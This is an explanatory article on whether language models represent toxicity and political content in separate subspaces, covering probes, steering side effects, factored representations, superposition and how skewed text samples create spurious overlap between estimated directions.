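# Whether language models represent toxicity and political content separately, and how overlap and leakage measure it

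## The question and the concepts needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text, such as its language, its tone, and whether it is abusive or political. Researchers can often detect these properties in the numbers with very simple tools, and they can change what the model writes by editing the numbers. How safely they can edit one property depends on whether the model represents it separately from others. Toxicity and politics are a useful pair to test because they often appear in the same text, and because developers have good reason to suppress toxicity but don't want to change a model's politics by accident.

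Suppose a company runs a chatbot and its engineers edit the model's internal numbers to make abusive output rarer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes one such method, which cut toxicity by a factor of up to 8.2 on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. To check for side effects, it reports perplexity (how well a model predicts ordinary text) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge). *GAPS* (2026), a newer toxicity method, reports the same two measures. Neither would show whether the model now avoids discussing elections or agrees more readily with the left, which the company would also want to know.

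Some evidence suggests that making a model less toxic may also change its political content. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification made models avoid mentioning minority identities, because the training data for toxicity classifiers linked those mentions to the toxic label. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) generated text that makes a model less toxic when the model trains on it, then ran a political classifier over that text. The classifier labelled 44.6% of it left and 30.2% right, compared with 50.8% and 23.3% for ordinary samples from the same model, GPT-2. These figures describe the training text, and the models trained on it may not have shifted in the same way. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured the behaviour of models they had edited to reduce hallucination (made-up facts). Depending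 on the model, political answers shifted by up to 25% towards the right or 28% towards the left, so an edit with no evident political content can change political answers. No published study appears to compare the internal representations of toxicity and politics directly, and much of the useful evidence comes from similar pairs, such as gender and profession.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

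Current language models are transformers, which turn each token of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors at a position and at earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to the vector at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. It often has more than a thousand entries, as Braun notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Because activations change from layer to layer, any claim about where a model represents a concept must specify the layer.

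An activation with two entries, *h* = (3, 1), is enough to show the operations. A *direction* is an arrow of length one in this space. Let *t* = (1, 0) be the toxicity direction. The dot product of *h* and *t*, 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, measures how far *h* extends along *t* and serves as a toxicity reading. *Projecting* *h* onto *t* keeps only the part along *t*, (3, 0). *Removing* *t* from *h* leaves the rest, (0, 1), whose toxicity reading is zero.

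The removal's effect on the political reading of *h* depends on the political direction. If that direction is upright, (0, 1), the reading is 1 both before and after the removal. If it is tilted, (0.6, 0.8), the reading falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 to 0.8, a loss of more than two thirds, even though the removal did not target politics.

A concept may need more than one direction. A *subspace* is the set of all sums of multiples of a few directions, such as a line for one direction or a plane for two. A *concept subspace* is the span of the few directions that a researcher estimates to carry a concept. If the columns of a matrix *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, projecting *h* onto it gives *UUᵀh*, and removing it from *h* leaves *h* − *UUᵀh*. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*,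 point out that any subspace satisfies the bare definition, so a researcher who calls one "the toxicity subspace" is making a claim that has to be tested.

Many estimates start from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, a toxicity probe gives (3, 1) a total of 3 and labels it toxic. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Steering* can help test whether it does. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or otherwise editing them, while it runs. For example, subtracting 2*t* from (3, 1) gives (1, 1). The upright political reading stays at 1, while the tilted one drops from 2.6 to 1.4. This drop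 of 1.2 is the size of the push, 2, times the cosine of the angle between the toxicity direction and the tilted political direction, 0.6. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for any number of directions.

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions. The *linear representation hypothesis*, in its simple form, is that many of them do. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes an activation as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. With the tilted political direction and one unit of each concept present, an apolitical insult is at (1, 0), a calm political remark is at (0.6, 0.8), and a political insult is at their sum, (1.6, 0.8).

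The stronger claim that every concept is a direction is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey also lists linear findings for detoxification and for liberal versus conservative perspective. These give some support for treating each concept as a direction, but they come from separate studies on mostly different models, so the angle between the two directions is unknown. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) stresses that the hypothesis does not imply a right angle. Networks may pack more concepts into a space than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. What counts as a right angle also depends on the choice of inner product, and the "causal inner product" is one proposal.

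### Three senses of "factorised"

A model has *factorised* two concepts if it represents them in separate subspaces, so that one can read or change either without the other. If reading or changing one also reads or changes the other, the concepts are *intertwined*, or *entangled*. People who say that a model has factorised two concepts may mean any of three different properties.

Toxicity and political content are geometrically separate when every direction in the toxicity subspace is at right angles to every direction in the political subspace, so the overlap between the subspaces is zero. They are informationally separate when nobody can predict politics from the toxicity subspace, or toxicity from the political subspace, better than by guessing. They are causally separate when changing toxicity does not affect how the model treats politics, and vice versa.

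Two directions can have no overlap and still show leakage, even in two dimensions. The upright directions are orthogonal. In a hypothetical collection of 100 texts from a comment section, 40 are both toxic and political, at (1, 1), 40 are neither, at (0, 0), 10 are only toxic, at (1, 0), and 10 are only political, at (0, 1). Guessing "political" whenever the toxicity coordinate is 1, and "not political" otherwise, is right for 80 of the 100 texts, although only half of them are political. The leakage here comes from the mix of texts, since with 25 of each kind the same guess would be right for only 50.

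Even when the angles and probes both indicate that toxicity and political content are separate, as they do for the balanced texts, removing toxicity can change the model's political output. Later layers might set how partisan the next sentence will be by adding half the toxicity coordinate to the political one. For (3, 1), that gives 2.5, which falls to 1 when toxicity is removed. A probe can also be wrong in the other direction. The score from a political probe with the tilted weights drops from 2.6 to 0.8 when toxicity is removed, but if later layers use only the second coordinate, the model's political output doesn't change.

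Real networks show similar gaps, though so far in related pairs of concepts. Earlier studies of HuBERT, a speech model, had found nearly orthogonal subspaces for speech sounds and for speakers. Naowarat and colleagues found that with some estimation methods, including the one those studies used, a probe could still recover speech sounds from the speaker subspace. In BERT, a text model, gender and profession were separate in the informational sense in only one direction. A probe could hardly predict a person's profession from the gender subspace, but could partly predict gender from the profession subspace.

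The gap between geometry and causation looks wider. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards roughly fifty behaviours each and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Part of the reason is that the angle between two directions is the same in either order, but steering towards the first behaviour can affect the second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

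The answer can also depend on which directions one measures, so two researchers could examine the same values in the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues studied four values that bear on climate questions, such as social justice and economic cost. The directions that probes used to detect these values were close to orthogonal, with cosines below 0.20, while directions found by comparing value-laden prompts with neutral ones had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. The paper calls the probe directions "causally inert", which seems too strong, because in its own test on a smaller model they steered about as selectively as the uncorrected prompt-based directions (a net effect of 5.8 against 5.9 percentage points). That result doesn't change the difference in overlap between the two kinds of directions.

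### Which politics, and which toxicity

A probe is trained to predict the labels its builder supplies, and a small change in those labels can greatly change its accuracy. Lee and colleagues recall a model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes on its activations did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy), but reached 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's on the same board.

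"Political" can refer to at least three labels. *Political topic* is whether a text is about politics. *Political leaning* is where it falls between left and right. *Political stance* is its position on a particular question, such as a carbon tax. A notice of a Senate vote has a political topic but no leaning. Leaning also doesn't determine stance, since a conservative economist may well favour a carbon tax.

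| Text | Political topic | Leaning | Stance on the tax | Toxic | Negative sentiment | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate votes on the carbon tax on Tuesday. | yes | none | none | no | no | no |
| As a conservative, I welcome the carbon tax. | yes | right | for | no | no | no |
| Only an idiot would vote for the carbon tax. | yes | unclear | against | yes | yes | no |
| The dog died in March and the house is too quiet. | no | none | none | no | yes | no |
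| Could you please explain how to break into my neighbour's safe? | no | none | none | no | no | yes |

Studies often conflate whether a text is political, which way it leans, and which way the model itself leans. Lu and colleagues used a classifier that labels texts left, right or centre, with no label for non-political text, so a change in topic could look like a change in leaning. Siu and colleagues measure leaning by how often a model agrees with left-leaning opinions. A separate test in their benchmark checks whether a model alters a user's stance when it rewords the user's opinion. Both tests measure the model's behaviour, not whether its activations represent the leaning of a text it reads. A model could represent a speech as conservative without tending to agree with it.

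*Toxic* text here means abusive text, such as slurs, insults and threats. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, remark that people often use "insults" and "political bias" interchangeably. Toxicity can also be confused with negative sentiment. Most toxic text is negative in tone, so Braun suggests that some entanglement between the two may be inherent, although plenty of negative text is not abusive. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers steered a small Gemma model towards "evil". The first effect was more words like "cold" and "sad", and the larger model used as a judge wrongly marked the results as evil. Because political news is often grim, a toxicity direction that partly represents negative tone could overlap with politics for reasons unrelated to abuse.

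Harmful requests need not contain toxic language. A person can politely ask for help with a burglary, and a model can politely comply. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop refusing harmful requests, agreement with toxic statements became much worse in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B. So, at least in the Qwen model, willingness to help with harm can change with little change in willingness to endorse abuse. A model can also produce less toxic text and still retain information about toxic concepts. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) found that a Gemma model steered away from toxicity still answered questions about these concepts coherently, apart from the particular toxic words that the steering had disturbed.

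### Two meanings of "leakage"

The literature uses *leakage* in conflicting ways. Naowarat and colleagues use it for information about a concept that remains outside that concept's own subspace. Pan and colleagues use it for the part of a steering push that affects other values. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses it for probability that shifts to neutral words during steering. From here on, *leakage* means only how accurately a probe can still decode a concept from outside that concept's estimated subspace. An *off-target shift* is a change in one concept's readout or behaviour caused by intervening on another. Either can occur without the other. For example, if a model stores toxicity in several places, leakage may be high for an estimated toxicity subspace, yet removing that subspace may leave politics unchanged.

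## Why a network might keep concepts apart or mix them

A language model learns how to represent toxicity and politics during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) to improve its predictions of the next token. This process could separate the two concepts or mix them, and there are reasons to expect either. Most of the evidence comes from small networks, synthetic data or other concepts, so applying it to toxicity and politics takes some inference.

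### Factored representations

Suppose someone reads the first few words of an online comment and guesses whether it is hostile and whether it is left-wing, right-wing or not political. There are 2 × 3 = 6 possible combinations. A complete record of the reader's beliefs gives each combination a probability, and because the six must add up to one, five numbers are enough. A smaller record stores the probabilities for hostility and politics separately, which takes one number for hostility and two for politics, or three in total.

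Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call these the joint and the factored representation. If the hidden factors have *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ states, the joint representation needs (*d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₙ) − 1 dimensions, while the factored one needs (*d*₁ − 1) + (*d*₂ − 1) + … + (*d*ₙ − 1). For five factors with three states each, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 10. The paper's *factored world hypothesis* is that transformers tend to learn the factored form, with each factor in its own orthogonal subspace, even when the joint form would predict better.

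Separate tallies save space by leaving out how the factors are correlated. In the hypothetical comment section described earlier, half the comments were toxic and half were political, so both tallies are 50%. Someone who has only these tallies and learns that a comment is political will still put the chance that it is toxic at 50%, when it is really 80%.

A model can represent concepts as separate factors without losing information even if they are correlated, as toxicity and politics are in many collections of text. The condition is *conditional independence*: after each token, the model can update its beliefs about each factor without reference to the others. Mathematically, each token acts on the model's beliefs through an operator, and this operator must split into a product of one operator per factor. Shai and colleagues prove that beliefs that start as a product of separate factors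 then stay that way, so the factored form loses nothing.

Correlated factors can meet this condition. If the word "senator" makes abuse more likely in the words that follow, toxicity and politics will be correlated across the collection. But a reader can raise the hostility tally when it sees the word, so it doesn't need a record of how the two tallies are linked.

Uncorrelated factors can also fail the condition. In a corpus where half of all comments are hostile and, independently, half are political, the word "disgraceful" might be equally common in comments that are hostile, political or both, and never appear in the rest. After this word, the three remaining combinations each have a probability of one third, so the tallies for hostile and political each stand at two thirds. Combining the tallies as if they were independent gives a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 that the comment is neither,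 which the word has ruled out. Whether a model can factor therefore depends on what each token reveals, not on whether the factors are correlated in the corpus.

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The researchers combined the five symbols into a single token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. They then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, with nothing in the data to indicate that each token stood for five symbols.

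The researchers counted how many dimensions they needed to capture 95% of the variation in the model's activations. By this measure, the factored representation should take 10 dimensions and the joint one 135, since many of the joint representation's 242 dimensions carry very little variation. The count fell from about 100 before training and settled at 11. Larger models with 480 entries per activation, enough for the full joint representation, gave similar results, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the factoring.

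They also measured the angles between the subspaces. They varied the symbols of one process at a time, held the other four fixed, and found the main directions in which the activations moved. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so these were close to orthogonal but overlapped slightly. In another run, each process depended on the outputs of the processes before it, as in the "senator" example, and the model still factored them.

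In the most informative runs, the researchers deliberately broke conditional independence by giving each token some chance of being replaced with a random one. The model couldn't distinguish genuine tokens from random ones, and a token that looked like noise given one process was also poor evidence about the other four. The best predictions therefore depended on representing how beliefs about the processes were linked. At every noise level, the activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the chance of replacement was 20%, they stayed near that number, which made the predictions somewhat less accurate. With more noise, they later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved. The models seem to learn a factored representation first and add the links only when prediction errors keep driving training in that direction.

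This is good evidence about small transformers trained on synthetic data, but toxicity and politics differ from that setting in two ways. First, each token in the noise-free runs identified exactly what every process had emitted, whereas a word like "disgraceful" could come from either politics or hostility. Real text may therefore be closer to the noisy runs, and a large model trains for long enough to learn any link that improves its predictions. Second, the processes were separate by construction, while "toxic" and "political" are labels that people apply to text, and they may not match the factors that help a model predict it. Shai and colleagues think large models should factor even more, because the size of a joint representation grows exponentially with the number of factors. That argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it which factors the models separate.

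### Superposition and the evidence from single neurons

A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard source for the idea that networks represent more than *n* features, where a feature is any property the network represents. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. This unwanted contribution is interference in a broad sense, which can occur without removing a subspace.

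Suppose a network represents toxicity, politics and sport as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A text that is only toxic then gives a political reading of −0.5, which the network can clear with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A text that is both toxic and political is harder to handle, because each concept partly cancels the other and both readings fall from 1 to 0.5.

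Features can therefore share space with little interference if they rarely occur together, but not if they often do. By this reasoning, training should push the directions for toxicity and politics closer to a right angle than those for toxicity and crystallography. However, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports evidence pointing the other way in features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. At a coarse scale, features that occurred in the same texts also lay near each other, far more than they would in a random arrangement. Features for mathematics and code, for example, formed a "lobe" of their own. Related meanings might explain both the nearness and the co-occurrence, so it isn't clear that features that often occur together but differ in meaning, such as those for toxicity and politics,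 would also lie near each other.

In a large model, the overlap forced on any one pair of concepts can be tiny. If activations have 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Small overlaps might still matter when many features are active at once. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, points out that interference of +0.1 and −0.1 averages to zero, but after a ReLU they become 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05. As more features are added, this drift can switch on features unrelated to the text. If so, steering on toxicity and politics together could disturb a third concept even when the first two are almost orthogonal. This is weak evidence for language models, because the proofs assume mostly random directions and a ReLU, and the experiments used features from CLEVR, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes.

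Much of the early support for superposition came from single neurons. In a transformer, a neuron is a unit in a layer that computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream. Many neurons appeared to be *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

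In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

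Later studies mostly support this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model had a single or dominant function, although some were truly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the name "John" in both cases.

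Toxicity and politics can overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron responds to only one of them because, as the title of a LessWrong post puts it, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If one neuron responded only to insults and added the vector (1, 0), and another responded only to politics and added (0.6, 0.8), the two concepts would have a cosine of 0.6. Concepts can also be nearly separate when the neurons' vectors overlap. In the smaller transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, 4 × 480 = 1,920 neurons wrote into only 120 dimensions, so most of their vectors could not be orthogonal to one another, yet the five factors ended up in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

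A concept subspace also combines the activity of many neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a few strongly active neurons. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

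A few neurons seem to capture only part of the information about whether text is harmful. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons they had selected usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text is a broader category than toxic text, and the neurons may have done worse than the classifiers partly because of how Shone and Dunlap chose them. Still, a researcher who finds one clean "insult" neuron has not necessarily found the whole toxicity subspace.

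### Fractured and entangled representations

A network can give the right outputs and still be badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. *Fractured* means the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. *Entangled*, in this paper, means mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage in the background.

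The main evidence is a comparison of two small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" images by repeatedly choosing favourites from a set of 15, with no target in mind. The researchers trained the other by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, until it drew effectively the same skull.

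Each neuron in these networks produces one number for every pixel, so all of its outputs can be shown as a picture. In the bred network, the pictures were symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and changing certain single weights altered the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained copy, the neurons formed a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull without producing a meaningful change. To check whether the copy was orderly along other combinations of neurons, the researchers tried some of them and also changed the weights along random directions. The disorder remained in both tests.

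The proposed explanation is the order in which the networks learned features. Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared before anything that looked like a face, so the eyes and mouth inherited it. The copy was trained directly on the finished image and learned its two sides separately. In an earlier study, researchers used the same algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images, and these networks were more bloated than the originals. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

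There is much less evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it counted different objects in different ways. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar, Clune and colleagues reply that better coverage might hide the fracture without removing it, which is possible but makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour. They also found that GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not in a sentence. That failure might come from fracture or from a strong tendency to write grammatical sentences.

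The skull result may not carry over to language models. A network that draws a single picture gains little from learning symmetry as a general rule, while a language model is trained on insults in millions of contexts and can gain from handling them together. The paper raises the possibility that training on many skulls would unify the representation. Shai and colleagues found factored representations in transformers they trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective, which is broadly the same method used to train the network to draw the skull. So gradient descent doesn't always produce entanglement, although it may do so where the data give few chances to learn a general rule.

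### Why a right angle may be the wrong test

The arguments so far treat concepts as separate when their directions are at right angles under the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no obvious reason to expect this angle to be meaningful. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that word. Training depends only on the probabilities that come from these scores, and many arrangements of vectors produce the same scores.

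In the earlier two-dimensional example, the toxicity direction (1, 0) and the tilted political direction (0.6, 0.8) had a cosine of 0.6 and gave the activation (3, 1) readings of 3 and 2.6. Stretching and skewing the space can change the directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the activation adjusted to (3, 2.6). Both readings stay the same, so a model that used them would make the same predictions, but the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out more generally that there are several linear representation hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Training may still favour some arrangements because, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, the optimisation method has its own biases.

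Park and colleagues choose a geometry to fit the meanings of concepts. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian translation are not separable, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once. Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a *causal inner product*, under which every pair of causally separable concepts is orthogonal.

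To estimate such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that knowing the value of one concept in a random vocabulary word gives little information about the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French doesn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to the formula ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*b*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the model's word vectors, which records how their entries vary together. In effect, the formula rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction. Several other inner products would satisfy the same assumptions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring this one.

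The assumption is about a list of words, each counted once, so a correlation between toxicity and politics in ordinary text doesn't violate it. This is an advantage over probes, which can learn such correlations. Park and colleagues observe that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could also learn to use signs of gender. Similarly, a toxicity probe trained on political arguments could pick up politics. But some single words, such as abusive names for political opponents, are both toxic and political, so the assumption would hold only roughly for this pair.

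The paper tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capital letters and several languages. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and the exceptions often made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with some language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. Pushing the activation from male towards female made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King".

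That selectivity is possible because the best vector for changing a concept can differ from the direction for reading it. In the tilted example, subtracting 2 × (0.8, −0.6) from (3, 1) gives (1.4, 2.2), which lowers the toxicity reading from 3 to 1.4 and leaves the political reading at 2.6. Subtracting the toxicity direction itself would change both readings, but a cosine of 0.6 between the reading directions doesn't rule out changing one concept alone.

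Applying the method to toxicity would be difficult, partly because it needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and the same is largely true of toxicity, since an insult can be a whole sentence of polite words. Park and colleagues also didn't study the middle layers, where much steering takes place. Other researchers have since used the inner product to test whether concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, and larger, patterned values as a sign that they remain associated.

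Those near-zero values are also open to a more basic objection. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that orthogonality of this kind is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces and appears even where it shouldn't. LLaMA-2's directions have thousands of entries, so two directions with no meaning would usually be nearly orthogonal too. This doesn't undermine the steering results or the proof that the ordinary angle is arbitrary, but it does make an overlap near zero weak evidence that two concepts are separate, unless pairs that ought to be related have a clearly higher overlap.

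### What to expect for toxicity and politics

Nearly orthogonal subspaces seem the most reasonable default expectation, because the experiment by Shai and colleagues is the only one here that compared separate and joint arrangements in transformers whose true factors were known. The default should be weak, since the data were so artificial. The table applies each account to toxicity and political topic, which are causally separable because both political and nonpolitical texts can be calm or abusive.

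| Account | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Two small, nearly orthogonal subspaces, plus a few dimensions for their combination if these improve prediction | A large overlap that remains when the texts are balanced |
| Superposition | A small overlap that shrinks as activations get wider | An overlap that is just as large in much wider models |
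| Fracture and entanglement | Several toxicity mechanisms, each tied to a kind of text | A toxicity direction from sports comments that works equally well on political ones |
| Causal geometry | Orthogonality under the adjusted inner product, whatever the ordinary angle | A clear overlap under the adjusted inner product |

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model. A model might represent hostility and politics in general in separate subspaces, but also have a small component for political abuse, because certain words, such as nicknames for the other side's voters, become likely only when text is both political and hostile. Toxicity would then be partly readable outside its main subspace, and this leakage would come from a link between the concepts that helps the model predict words.

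Fracture would produce leakage for a different reason. Suppose a model detects insults in sports comments, gaming chats and political arguments with three separate mechanisms. If a researcher estimated the toxicity subspace from sports comments and removed it, the model would still represent political insults. The mechanism for political insults might also respond to political words in general. Toxicity and politics would then overlap only in political arguments, and an average over all three kinds of text could hide the overlap.

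Under superposition, a small model that is short of space packs unrelated features together, so toxicity might overlap with cooking about as much as with politics. Cammarata found that smaller image models instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one car neuron that covered many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, a small one might represent "angry political argument" as a single concept, which a larger model splits into anger and politics. Toxicity would then overlap more with politics than with cooking, especially in small models.

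The expected overlap also depends on whether the political label marks topic (whether a text is political) or leaning (left or right). Toxicity and leaning are causally separable, since people on the left and the right can both be calm or abusive. But a text that isn't political has no leaning to vary, so topic and leaning are not causally separable. None of these accounts gives a reason to expect a right angle between topic and leaning, so overlap between them would not be a sign of entanglement.

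## Building texts in which toxicity and politics vary independently

To compare a model's toxicity and political directions, a researcher must estimate both from labelled texts. One simple estimate is the *mean difference*, which is the average activation for toxic texts minus the average for civil texts. If most of the toxic texts are also about politics, as they are in ordinary online text, the difference will include a political component even if the model represents the two concepts separately.

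### Toxicity and politics in online text

Political discussion online is usually more toxic than other discussion, though the gap varies a lot. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, studied replies on Reddit, whose forums are called subreddits. Political replies were more toxic than non-political ones in both political and non-political subreddits, but toxicity also depended on the forum. When people discussed politics with someone from the other side, 29.8% of replies were toxic in political subreddits and 24.4% in non-political ones. A researcher who took political comments from r/politics and non-political ones from r/gaming would therefore exaggerate the link between politics and toxicity.

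The link also differs between languages. *The Constant in HATE* (Tufa, Markov and Vossen, 2024) compared 80 topics on Reddit in six languages and found that politics and world news were the most toxic overall. But the most toxic topics included cryptocurrency, travel and cars in German, and technology and gaming in Spanish. The German result may come from poor labels. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if it contained any word from a long list, and native speakers who checked a sample judged only 7% of the flagged German comments to be toxic.

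Toxicity also varies within political content. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, labelled 726,566 posts on X from the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. About 15% were toxic. The rate was 21.4% for right-leaning posts, 18.9% for left-leaning posts and 4.0% for posts with no clear leaning. It was 5.2% for posts about climate change and 57.8% for posts about violent crime. The crime figure is probably too high because, as Cao and colleagues warn, the classifier may confuse descriptions of violence with hostility. Still, a researcher who collected political texts mainly about climate change would find a much weaker link between politics and toxicity than one who collected texts about immigration, where 29.2% of posts were toxic.

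Removing toxic posts also changes what the remaining posts are about, so it doesn't solve the problem. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) studied five million US political tweets using Perspective, a widely used service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Deleting every tweet with a score above 0.8 removed only 3% of the tweets but changed the overall content about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. Insults of politicians and discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter shrank the most.

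Machine-written text can have the same problem. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 35.61% of political items were toxic and 0.22% were safe, with most of the rest rated "edgy". Researchers who ask a language model to write political and non-political texts should check their toxicity before using them.

### How the sample alone creates an overlap

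Suppose a model does keep toxicity and politics apart, and its activation for a text is

*h* = *t* × *a* + *p* × *b* + noise.

Here *t* is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a civil one, and *p* is 1 for a political text and 0 for a non-political one. The true toxicity direction, *a*, and the true political direction, *b*, have length one and are at right angles to each other. The noise is unrelated to either label, so it averages out over many texts.

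Now suppose half the texts are toxic, and 60% of the toxic texts but only 20% of the civil ones are political. Out of 100 texts, 30 are toxic and political, 20 are toxic and non-political, 10 are civil and political, and 40 are civil and non-political. The average activation is *a* + 0.60*b* for the toxic texts and 0.20*b* for the civil ones, so the mean difference for toxicity is *a* + 0.40*b*.

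The same thing happens to the political direction. Of the 40 political texts, 30 are toxic, or 75%. Of the 60 non-political texts, 20 are toxic, or 33%. The mean difference for politics is *b* + 0.42*a*, and the cosine between the two estimates is

(0.40 + 0.42) / (√(1 + 0.40²) × √(1 + 0.42²)) ≈ 0.70.

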